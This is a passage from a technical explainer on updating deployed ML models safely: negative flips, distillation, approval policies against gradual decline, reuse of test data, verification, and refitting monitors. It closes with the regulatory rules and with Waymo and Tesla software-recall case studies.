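In the example, this ratio is 2% / (95% × 4%), or 53%. The two versions share many of their strengths, but the new one still makes about half as many new errors as an unrelated model with the same accuracy would.

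Resistance to attack can flip in the same way. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) points out that an updated model can lose robustness on inputs where the old model was robust, and that a test on ordinary images would not show this loss.

To count flips, engineers have to keep the result for every test image, not just the total. Per-image results also make the comparison of averages more sensitive. If the two versions were equally accurate, each would be right on about 250 of the 500 images that only one of them gets right, with a standard deviation of 11. A split of 300 to 200 is more than four standard deviations from even, so the improvement is almost certainly real.

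Two hundred images are few enough for a person to look at. Some will have wrong labels. The company can sort the rest by situation and by how much harm the error could do, then set limits in advance, for example that the model may not again miss a pedestrian from an earlier serious field report.

### Training a new version to keep its correct answers

A company could reach a negative flip rate of zero by never changing the model, so the aim is to reduce flips without giving up the improvement. One approach is distillation, which trains the new model to imitate the old model's scores as well as to match the labels. Ordinary distillation copies the old model's mistakes too. Yan and colleagues therefore propose focal distillation, which adds this term to the usual training error:

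Σ [α + β · c(x)] · ½ ‖new scores(x) − old scores(x)‖²

c(x) is 1 if the old model was right on image x and 0 if it was wrong. With α = 1 and β = 5, imitation counts six times as much on images the old model got right as on images it got wrong.

They tested this by training the same small network twice on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The old network's error rate was 30.24%.

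| Method | New error rate | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Ordinary distillation | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| Focal distillation | 30.47% | 2.35% |
| Groups of 16 networks, for both old and new | 25.98% | 1.70% |

Focal distillation removed nearly two-thirds of the flips with almost no loss of accuracy. However, setting β to 20 raised the error rate to 33.55% and the flip rate to 6.94%, a worse result than using no distillation. Averaging 16 networks worked best, but it takes 16 times the computation for every image, and a car's computer is unlikely to have that much to spare.

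Reducing negative flips raised the error rate more when the new model was expected to be more accurate. Moving to a larger network lowered the error rate from 30.24% to 25.85%, with 4.89% negative flips. Focal distillation cut negative flips to 2.92% but raised the error rate to 26.53%, losing about a sixth of the improvement.

Negative flips are hardest to avoid when developers add new classes, because the model can now mistake an old class for a new one. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding a bonus to the new classes' scores during training and removing it afterwards. To overcome the bonus, the model must learn to score the old classes higher by a wider margin on their own images, and some of that margin remains after the bonus is removed. To protect accuracy on the new classes, the method also trains the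 model to imitate a second network trained normally on all the classes. On ImageNet, one version of the method reduced negative flips from 9.15% to 6.09% and left the overall error rate about the same (32.76%, against 32.88% without the method).

Developers can also aim to minimize the error rate while keeping the negative flip rate below a chosen limit. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), earlier work framed the problem this way but then relaxed the limit into a distillation term, so it is no longer strict. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) instead mixes the old and new weights, much like the repair for forgetting described earlier.

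All of these methods treat one flip like any other, so they don't replace a separate check for each important situation.

### Sending doubtful inputs back to the old version

Another idea is to keep both versions running and use the old one wherever the new one has probably got worse. This requires a signal that predicts flips without labels. Sheng and Lu looked for such a signal in language models, using six pairs of successive versions and six sets of questions on general knowledge, mathematics and programming. They tried the new model's confidence, the old model's confidence, and several measures of how much the two versions' outputs or internal values differ.

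No signal worked in every setting. On multiple-choice questions that the old model had answered correctly, low confidence in the new model predicted flips well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85 on the main set. But in use, nobody knows which questions the old model got right. When the test also included questions the old model had got wrong, the AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, because the new model's confidence is also low on questions that both versions get wrong. On programming tasks, comparing the two versions' probabilities often added useful information.

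Sheng and Lu then sent the riskiest 10% of questions to the old model in three cases. Only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points, or three programming problems out of 164, and there the signal flagged five of the 17 flips. They also chose the signals after seeing the results, so a company would probably do less well. For now, running two versions looks expensive for the few correct answers it recovers.

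### Gradual decline through approved updates

A model can get steadily worse if a company tests each update only against the previous version. Small differences are hard to measure, and the company may accept slightly lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms or a faster model. Suppose an update may be at most one percentage point worse than the current version. Ten updates could each pass and together make the model ten points worse. Comparing every update with the original instead would limit the total loss to one point.

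Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for models that diagnose a disease. Their rule accepted an update if neither sensitivity (the share of sick patients that the model flags) nor specificity fell by more than five points and at least one rose. In the first simulation, each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next. Each update looked like a reasonable trade, but both measures fell over time.

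The table shows sensitivity under four policies. The first two columns give sensitivity at the end of the simulation. The last gives the average over the whole period, which is higher when a policy approves good updates quickly.

| Policy | Proposals get slowly worse | Proposals improve, then rise and fall | Proposals improve in large steps (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.682 |
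| Compare with the last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.771 |
| Compare with the original | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.779 |
| Compare with every approved version | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.753 |

Comparing each proposed update with the last version led to a loss of seven points when the proposals got slowly worse. Comparing it with the original prevented that but didn't protect later gains, because once the model had improved, a much worse version could still beat the original and replace it. Comparing it with every approved version prevented both problems, but required more evidence before approving each update, so patients waited longer for the better model.

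A company can apply this by keeping the original model and the best later version in working order and running both alongside the candidate on each new test set. Comparing the candidate's new score with the original's score from three years ago would not separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing the data.

These simulations used artificial models and 50 runs for each setting, so the exact figures matter less than the pattern. The guarantee also depends on conditions staying stable. In another simulation, the ranking of old and new models changed over time, and the strictest policy ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for the unchanged original model. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) also warns that such controls on repeated testing hold only if the data distribution stays the same.

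### Reusing one test set

Labelled test data are expensive, so developers are tempted to test every update on the same set. They then learn something about that set from each result. An engineer who looks at the failed test images and collects more training images like them has fitted the model to the test set, even if no test image enters the training data.

The problem remains even if developers learn only whether each update passed. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who had 100 test cases and proposed 50 updates. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer gave weight to irrelevant variables, one at a time, and went further in the same direction whenever an update passed. With an ordinary test that has a 10% false-approval rate, the developer got at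 least one worse model approved in 75% of runs. By the end, the tests indicated that the AUROC had risen by at least 0.02, but on average it had fallen by 0.025.

The simplest correction divides the permitted 10% equally among all the tests the developer might run. If each pass-or-fail result affects what the developer tests next, there are 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 different tests that might be run in a sequence of 15. Each test's share is then only 0.0003%, which is so strict that few good updates could pass.

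Feng and colleagues recover some of this lost power in two ways. When an update passes, its share of the permitted error goes to later tests. Their methods also account for the similarity between successive versions, which makes testing several of them less risky than testing unrelated models. In a second simulation, with 800 test cases, 15 tests and mostly good updates, the simple correction approved two updates on average. Reusing the error from passed tests raised the average to 4.5. Adding a plan that the developer had written in advance raised it to 5.5, and the final approved model had an AUROC of about 0.80 instead of 0.75.

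These corrections help hospitals, which may have only a few hundred labelled cases. The operator of a large driving fleet can avoid much of the problem by labelling new test images for each major release and holding back another set for occasional use. Old field reports should also stay in the test, but only to check that known errors haven't come back. After engineers have tuned several versions against those reports, a perfect score on them is weak evidence of how the model will handle new situations.

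### When a proof survives an update

A proof that every input in D_in gives an output in D_out holds only for the weights the network had when it was verified. Retraining changes those weights, and redoing the whole proof may take a long time. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) shows how to reuse parts of the old proof.

Many proofs work through the network one layer at a time. A set S₁ contains every possible output of the first layer, a set S₂ contains everything the second layer can produce from S₁, and so on until the last set, which lies inside D_out. After an update, engineers can keep the old sets and check only whether each new layer still maps its old input set into its old output set. If every layer passes, the property holds for the new network. The checks are small and can run at the same time. If one layer fails, engineers can enlarge its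 output set and recompute the sets that follow until one fits inside the old set for its layer. If none does, they have to start over.

A related problem arises when the weights stay the same but the fleet meets inputs outside D_in, so the proof has to cover a wider range. Cheng and Yan give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. ReLU replaces a negative number with zero:

n₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)

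n₂ = ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂)

n₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

n₄ = ReLU(2n₁ + 2n₂ − n₃)

Taken separately, n₁ and n₂ are each at most 3, and n₃ is at least 0, so n₄ is at most 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 − 0 = 12. Suppose the rest of the old proof relies on this bound, and the inputs can now go up to 1.1. The same calculation gives upper bounds of 3.1 for n₁ and n₂ and 12.4 for n₄, so the old proof seems to fail.

But n₁ is largest when x₂ is −1, and n₂ is largest when x₂ is 1.1, so they can't both reach 3.1 at the same time. An exact calculation shows that the maximum of n₄ is 6.2, when x₁ is −1 and x₂ is 1.1. Since 6.2 is below 12, the rest of the old proof still applies, and engineers need an exact calculation for only the first two layers.

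A Lipschitz constant offers another shortcut for a wider input range. It is a number ℓ that limits how fast the output can change:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ℓ · |x − x′|

Suppose ℓ is 100, every new input lies within 0.02 of an old one, and the old outputs were all between 1 and 8. Each new output can differ from the output for a nearby old input by at most 2, so the new outputs lie between −1 and 10. If all outputs from −10 to 10 are safe, this completes the proof without any analysis of the network's internals.

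Cheng and Yan tested their methods on a one-tenth-scale car that followed a lane using a camera. Its network turned each image into a single number, the horizontal position of the next point to steer towards. Reusing the proof took 0.16% to 5.27% of the original proving time when the input range was widened. When the weights changed, it took 4.19% to 37.52%, counting only the slowest of the checks that could run in parallel.

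This is still far from a production driving network. The proof tools could not handle the whole network, so the proof covered only the layers after the convolutional layers that process the image, and it started from ranges of internal values rather than images. Cheng and Yan also kept the convolutional layers fixed during retraining so that each version had the same starting point, whereas a company that retrains its whole detector changes those layers too. The property they proved, a bound on one steering value, is also much simpler than a correct box around every pedestrian.

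A proof that does not involve the network, like the taxiway guarantee, avoids the problem. After an update, engineers would only have to remeasure how often the monitor stops the aircraft.

### Refitting the monitors

An update can also make existing monitors less effective, even if it improves the model's accuracy. Suppose the old classifier makes 500 errors in 10,000 images, and a monitor that rejects low-confidence outputs catches 90% of them, so 50 reach the rest of the system. The new version makes only 400 errors but assigns them higher confidence. The same threshold then catches only 60% of them, and 160 get through, more than three times as many as before.

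Monitors that store internal values are tied even more closely to one version of the model. Suppose an update only swapped the second and third neurons in a layer, along with their connections. Every output would stay the same, but an image that used to produce the pattern 001 would now produce 010, and a monitor that requires an exact match could reject a correct output. Real retraining makes less orderly changes to what the neurons respond to, so stored patterns, boxes and distances can stop being valid for the updated model.

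| Monitor | What to do after an update |
|---|---|
| Rules on speed, position or weather | Keep them, but check that the new version works right up to the limits |
| Rules on brightness and other image properties | Recalculate them if the training data changed |
| Feature distances, activation patterns and boxes | Rebuild them by running reference images through the new version |
| Confidence threshold | Calibrate the new scores, then choose the threshold again |
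| Classifier trained on the model's errors | Retrain it on the new version's errors |
| Comparison with lidar or a second camera | Keep the method, but measure the alarm rate again |

Salvi and colleagues criticise existing activation monitors for ignoring retraining. Retraining affects their own monitor less, because the conditions in its readable rules mean the same thing whatever the network's weights are. After the detector is retrained, the monitor can also start from its existing rules and keep learning. It predicts each new case before learning from it, so engineers can follow its accuracy as it adapts. Until it adapts, some rules may be out of date. For example, if retraining has fixed the detector's errors on clear city nights, a rule that excludes those nights only reduces availability.

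Engineers should fit the monitor on images that the new model did not train on, because networks tend to be unusually confident about their own training images. They then need another set of images to test the model, monitor and fallback together. In this combined test, a negative flip is a case that the old combination handled safely, perhaps by slowing down, but the new one does not.

Performance tracking needs the same care, because confidence corrections, the normal error rate in an alarm rule, and records of success, such as 300 wheelchair users detected without a miss, apply only to one version of the model. Engineers can often recover that evidence for a new version by running it on recordings of the same encounters, provided that those recordings weren't used in training.

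### Shadow mode, staged release and rollback

After these tests, a company can run the new version in shadow mode while the old one still controls the cars. Herd and colleagues describe shadow mode as a way to gather field evidence without putting anyone at risk. It can reveal new errors on live inputs, a sudden change in how often the model reports pedestrians, and responses that are too slow on the car's own computer.

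It also reduces the number of labels needed. If both versions give the same answer to an image, that image can't be a negative flip, so people need to label only the disagreements. Suppose the versions disagree on 5% of live images, and the new one is right in 60% of those cases and the old one in 40%. The gain in accuracy is 5% × (60% − 40%), or one percentage point. With labels for 500 random disagreements, the standard error of that gain is about 0.2 points. With labels for 500 random images from the whole stream, it would be about 1 point, as large as the gain itself, and the engineers could not tell whether the new version was better.

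Shadow mode can't show what the new version's actions would have caused. If the new planner would have braked and the old one did not, the recording contains only what happened without braking. Shadow mode also can't show how people would have reacted to the new version.

A staged release tests those consequences on a small scale first, for example by updating 1% of cars, then 10%, then all of them. Engineers should choose the first cars at random and compare them with cars that still run the old version on the same days. If the first cars all belong to employees in a sunny city, good results there may not carry over to a rainy one.

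Small release stages mostly catch frequent failures. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a day, and the old version needs one critical intervention every 100,000 miles while the new one needs two. Over a million miles, engineers would expect ten interventions with the old version and 20 with the new. An alarm set at 16 interventions would catch this doubling about 84% of the time, and would go off about 5% of the time if the new version were no worse than the old. The whole fleet drives a million miles in a day, but 1% of it would take 100 days. A fault that occurs every 1,000 miles would appear about ten times in that smaller group on the first day. A company therefore has to base the length of each stage on the failure rate it needs to rule out, and it should use a sequential test if it checks the results every day.

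Rollback returns the cars to the old version. This limits harm and can help engineers find the cause of a problem. If the problem stops in the cars that were rolled back but continues in the others, the update is probably responsible. The old model needs its old monitor, thresholds and image processing, so engineers have to store and restore them all as one package, and rehearse the switch. They should also decide beforehand what will trigger a rollback.

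Rolling back to the old version is less attractive if it has a dangerous fault of its own, which may be why the company updated it. Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) may then be safer than running either version in the full ODD. Rolling back also can't undo the new version's crashes or missed cancers.

### What the rules require

The rules on deployed models differ by industry and country. The table shows what developers must monitor and which changes need new approval.

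| Rules | What to monitor | Which changes need fresh approval |
|---|---|---|
| US medical devices (FDA) | Deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, plus whatever an authorised plan requires | Changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless an authorised plan covers them |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Performance and continued compliance throughout the system's lifetime | Substantial modifications, which exclude changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment |
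| UN vehicle regulations | Safety-relevant incidents and gaps in safety that appear in use | Updates that affect a system's type approval |
| EU aviation (EASA) | Measures and thresholds that the applicant sets before approval (guidance) | Major changes need EASA's approval; an authorised design organisation can approve minor ones |

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, used to approve only fixed algorithms and required a new submission for significant changes. In 2019 it proposed letting companies describe future changes in advance, but as Feng, Emerson and Simon noted, the proposal did not specify how to test them. In 2022 Congress created a legal basis for this approach in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer can now submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer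 can make the changes it describes without another submission.

The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI-enabled software, finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the data, the retraining, the performance tests and how the update reaches users. For a model that reads scans, a plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above stated limits. It could not allow retraining a breast-cancer model to detect lung cancer instead, because the device has to stay within its intended use.

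Section 515C also contains a partial defence against gradual decline. Manufacturers bring many devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. They must compare the new device with the version of the earlier one that the FDA cleared or approved, not one since changed under a plan. But a newly cleared device can serve as the reference for a later one, so decline across several clearances is still possible.

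The **EU AI Act** has its strictest requirements for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and systems used in areas such as hiring. Article 72 requires providers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Article 15(4) requires developers of systems that continue to learn in use to remove or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which is the feedback loop that corrupted the hospital records in the intensive-care simulation.

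Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure in which a provider shows that the system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that continues to learn, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. This approach resembles the FDA's and has the same weakness, since its protection depends on the quality of the plan. A plan that compares each version only with the previous one, on a test set that never changes, would permit the kinds of decline described above.

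The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. These requirements mostly don't apply to cars and aircraft, which the Act leaves to the EU's separate vehicle and aviation laws.

**UN rules on automated driving.** Countries that apply the UN vehicle regulations approve each type of vehicle before manufacturers can sell it. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping. It requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents that the system causes, report critical ones to the approval authority, and have a process for correcting safety gaps that appear after vehicles are on the road. In January 2026 a UN working party agreed on a draft of a broader regulation for automated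 driving systems, which adds requirements for a safety case, audits of the manufacturer's safety management, and regular reporting once vehicles are in use.

UN Regulation No. 156 covers vehicle software updates in general. Before each update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects any system with type approval. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority before releasing it. If an update fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to roll back to the previous version or enter a safe state. This rollback requirement does not cover an update that installs correctly but causes the vehicle to miss more pedestrians.

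The United States doesn't use type approval for cars. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator acts mainly through investigations and recalls.

**EASA and learning in service.** The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning (2024) covers models that learn before approval and then stay frozen, but not models that keep learning in operation. A company can still collect data in flight, retrain the model on the ground and submit the result as a change to the aircraft's design. Under the guidance, applicants should also define measures, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods before approval, and use them in service to check that their design assumptions still hold.

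None of these rules limits negative flips, so a manufacturer could satisfy them with an update that improves the required averages but adds errors in a rare situation. The exception is when the manufacturer's own plan or the reviewing authority requires case-by-case results.

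## What happened when driving systems were updated in service

After a software release in August 2025, some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its stop signals were still active. According to Waymo, earlier versions had not done this. The public record is unusually detailed because US manufacturers have to file a report with NHTSA when they recall a vehicle or its software. (A recall of this kind has nothing to do with a detector's recall. For software, it often just means an update sent over the air.)

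A US school bus picking up or dropping off children flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm, a hinged stop sign. In Texas, where most of the publicly documented cases happened, drivers must stop and stay stopped while the bus shows these signals.

### A new forecast and an old priority

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including city buses and school buses. The 20 August release changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting at a stopped school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so it drove on to clear the path.

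The stated fault was therefore in prediction and its effect on planning, not in object detection. These cars had slowed or stopped for the bus, and the same thing could have happened with a perfect detector.

The planner's priorities were probably wrong before August, but the older predictions rarely exposed the mistake. An engineer who tested the new prediction method separately from the planner might have found it more accurate on average and approved it. Waymo changed the priorities so that staying still for an active school bus now comes before getting out of the way.

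The August release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found this through field monitoring and later identified it as the first known case of the problem. Its engineers worked out the cause in October, while investigating a fleet-wide rise in how often cars passed extended stop arms. Waymo mentions no alarm inside the cars that alerted engineers to the problem.

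On 30 October, Waymo decided to release a fix without waiting for its next scheduled version. It updated the cars in stages from 5 to 17 November, so the first cars received the fix 44 days after the first known event and the last cars received it after 56 days. In December it recalled 3,067 vehicles. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report from Atlanta (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). A driverless Waymo car there had stopped for a school bus, also on 22 September, and then driven around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week at the time, and NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

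### Evidence from cameras on the buses

School buses in Austin, Texas, have cameras that film vehicles passing the stop arm, so the school district could count Waymo's violations without relying on the company. Austin ISD's letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), lists 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five happened after 5 November, when Waymo wrote to assure the district that software updates were in place. In one of them, a student was still in the road.

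Waymo only began installing the fix on 5 November and took 12 days to finish, so some of the five cars may still have had the old software. The five cases are therefore weaker evidence against the fix than they seem, but they do show that the assurance came too early.

The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it had a more thorough fix. This would have temporarily narrowed the cars' operational design domain (ODD), but Waymo refused. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company believed that the November update was sufficient and had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman quotes the district's police chief as saying that Waymo did not agree with the district's risk assessment.

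In December, the district lent Waymo seven school buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session in a parking lot, where two Waymo cars collected data on the buses' light patterns. A district official said that two or three more violations followed. The session suggests that Waymo also wanted its cars to recognise the signals better, a separate problem from the priorities it had changed in November. Data from a parking lot would contain little of the surrounding traffic that a prediction system has to interpret.

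By early February 2026 the district had counted 24 cases, five more than ten or eleven weeks earlier, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*. If schools were closed for about three of those weeks, the rate had fallen from 1.5 a week to roughly 0.7. At the old rate, the chance of five or fewer cases would have been less than 5%. These figures fit Waymo's statement to the newspaper that it had seen "material improvement", but its cars were still passing school buses.

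### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

At least one of the later cases had a different cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. On a clear, dry morning, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus.

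Waymo's November fix could not have prevented this. The car was waiting correctly and requested human help in an uncertain case, as a cautious design should. The fallback failed because the person gave the wrong answer.

Six vehicles passed the bus, and all but the Waymo car were apparently driven by people. This somewhat supports Waymo's comparison with human drivers, though one bus stop can't establish a rate. But a software mistake can recur in thousands of cars until somebody fixes it, whereas the five drivers each made the mistake separately.

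### Why the number of later incidents is not a failure rate

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a review of whether a recall solved the problem. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix on 17 November 2025. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

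Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received "no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The article adds that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential.

NHTSA's statement does not prove that the fix failed, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. About nine weeks passed between mid-September, when the faulty release reached most cars, and 17 November. Nearly a year then passed before the query, including perhaps 36 weeks of school. If incidents had continued at the same weekly rate, 36 of every 45 incidents, or 80%, would have come after the fix.

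| Share of incidents after the fix | Before, per school week | After, per school week | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.4 | 1.7 | Down by about 60% |
| 80% | 2.2 | 2.2 | None |
| 90% | 1.1 | 2.5 | More than doubled |

The table assumes 100 incidents in total, none of them before mid-September 2025. All three rows fit the phrase "a majority".

Waymo's fleet also changed between its December 2025 recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, and its November 2026 recall, which covered 4,488, although the second figure includes a newer generation of the driving system. A larger fleet encounters more school buses, so the number of incidents can rise even if each car has become safer.

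People were also looking harder for cases after the news reports of autumn 2025. School districts had a reason to search their camera footage, and NHTSA required Waymo to hand over every allegation it knew of. A city whose buses have no cameras may still report almost nothing. If Waymo and the districts matched their lists of cases, capture-recapture could roughly estimate how many went unreported.

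A failure rate needs the number of times that cars encountered a stopped school bus:

failure rate = buses passed illegally / stopped buses encountered

If Waymo's cars had passed 40 of 10,000 stopped school buses before the fix and 60 of 60,000 afterwards, most incidents would have come after the fix, but the failure rate would have fallen from 0.4% to 0.1%. Calculating the actual rates requires the number of stopped buses the cars encountered. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (December 2025), NHTSA told Waymo to state how often each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, how the company had learned of each incident, and what role remote assistance had played.

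Waymo's figure of no citations since March has similar limits. A car gets a citation only if somebody records the violation and an authority acts on it, and schools were closed for part of that time. But Waymo received 12 citations in about seven weeks in autumn 2025, so if enforcement has been equally strict since then, receiving none over several months of school is a large improvement.

The later incidents may also have several causes, as the remote assistant's error shows. The November fix could have fully corrected the original fault without correcting most of the current ones. This is presumably why NHTSA is examining the causes as well as the remedy.

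### A Tesla update withdrawn within a day

Tesla dealt with a faulty update much faster in October 2021, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021) gives an almost hourly chronology. Late on Saturday 23 October, the company released a new version of its driver-assistance software to drivers in its limited test programme. By the next morning, drivers were reporting false collision warnings and sudden automatic braking.

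Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update on cars that had not yet installed it. On the others, it switched off the collision warnings and emergency braking, restored an earlier version, or did both. By Sunday evening its engineers could reproduce the fault reliably and had written a fix. They tested it overnight and began releasing it on Monday morning. The recall covered 11,728 vehicles, and Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries.

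The fault was in the connection between two computer chips, which could fail when a parked car woke from a standby mode in which one chip had been asleep. The neural networks on that chip then ran less regularly than they should, so the system sometimes wrongly calculated negative speeds for nearby vehicles, which could set off the brakes.

This explanation doesn't require a mistake in the networks' weights, so a checksum on the weights could have passed even while the car braked for no reason. Timing each network's outputs would probably have revealed that the networks were running irregularly.

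Tesla drivers caught the fault because sudden braking is hard to miss. The company received 39 relevant reports in two days, or about one for every 300 cars. Waymo's school-bus fault was harder to notice from inside the car, since a passenger might not have seen the stop arm and some of the cars were empty. Tesla could also switch off the faulty features while people kept driving, although this temporarily left those cars without automatic emergency braking.

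### Freeway driving stopped before a fix existed

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two times in spring 2026 when the company restricted freeway driving by its driverless cars, which can't hand control to a passenger. In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the fleet responded to planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, before it knew the causes.

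The company later concluded that the system had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zones, or both. It began installing a fix on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The fix improved recognition of construction zones, changed the priorities, and made cars slow down when they might be in one.

The problem returned in the autumn, with eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). This time Waymo did not stop freeway driving, but updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, as *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) recounts. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones. The next day, a car tried to overtake police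 officers who were holding back traffic with a moving roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder (Rivers, 2026).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo halted freeway driving in the rest of the country. On 19 November, the company filed a recall without a finished remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

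In the spring, Waymo had taken the safer course of stopping first and repairing later. In the autumn, it relied on an update while its cars kept using freeways, and the regulator acted first in California. Waymo accepted a restriction on freeways but refused the school district's request, perhaps because the district's restriction would have disrupted service more. A robotaxi can often reach the same destination on ordinary streets, whereas the district wanted all of Waymo's cars in the city off the road for about eight hours each school day.

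The second recall that Waymo filed on 19 November concerned junctions where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a car was following an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal reports that Waymo had already finished installing its fix for this problem on 6 November.

### Release tests that could have caught these faults

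The suggested tests below are inferences from the published causes, and the companies may have run some of them in another form.

| Fault | What brought it to light | Release test that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars leave a stopped school bus | Field monitoring, a media report and school-bus cameras | Simulated waits that last until the stop arm retracts |
| Remote assistant gives a wrong answer | The school district's report and video | A trial in which assistants answer questions about recorded buses |
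| Tesla cars brake for no reason | Drivers' reports | Drives in traffic after waking the car from each standby mode |
| Waymo cars enter closed freeway lanes | Waymo's reviews of fleet incidents, then California's regulator | Simulated closures with unfamiliar layouts and a second hazard nearby |
| Waymo car loses sight of a traffic officer | A collision | Simulated junctions where a vehicle hides the officer for several seconds |

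The school-bus fault would have been fairly easy to test for, given recordings of cars that had waited correctly. The recorded images remain accurate as long as the new version also stays still, and if it starts to move, the test has found the error. Each such case would be a negative flip. The recording must cover the whole wait, because a test that ended when the car stopped would have passed the August release.

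The timing of the release may also have hidden the fault. Most US schools are closed for much of the summer, so a version running in shadow mode in July would have encountered very few school buses with their stop arms out. A staged release in late August would have had the same problem in places where school had not yet started. To test for seasonal situations, engineers need to keep recordings from other times of year and include them in every release test.

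A runtime monitor could have added protection by enforcing a simple rule that the car must not pass a school bus while the system detects an extended stop arm, whatever the planner proposes. The rule would not have helped on 12 January, however, if the car had not recognised the signals with enough confidence. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor would probably not have helped, because the system had encountered school buses many times before.

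In doubtful cases, the car could wait until two assistants have separately confirmed that the bus is inactive. Suppose cars send 500 questions a week about buses whose signals are on, and assistants wrongly answer "No" to 1% of them. With one assistant per question, five cars a week would be sent past an active bus. With two assistants per question, and if their mistakes were unrelated, this would fall to about one car every 20 weeks. The actual benefit would be smaller because both assistants would be looking at the same video, perhaps with the same glare on the lights. Cars would also wait longer behind some parked buses, but this seems a small drawback compared with the risk of hitting a child.

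A trial of the assistants would also have to be fairly large, because by the rule of three, 300 correct answers in a row would still be compatible with a 1% error rate.

Finding the fault in Tesla's software through testing required running it on the car's own computer, because replaying recorded video through the neural networks on an ordinary workstation would never have put one of the car's chips to sleep. A smaller first stage of the release might not have revealed the fault either. If Tesla had started with 1% of the 11,728 cars and drivers had reported the fault at the same rate, the expected number of reports in the first two days would have been 0.4, with about a two-thirds chance of none.

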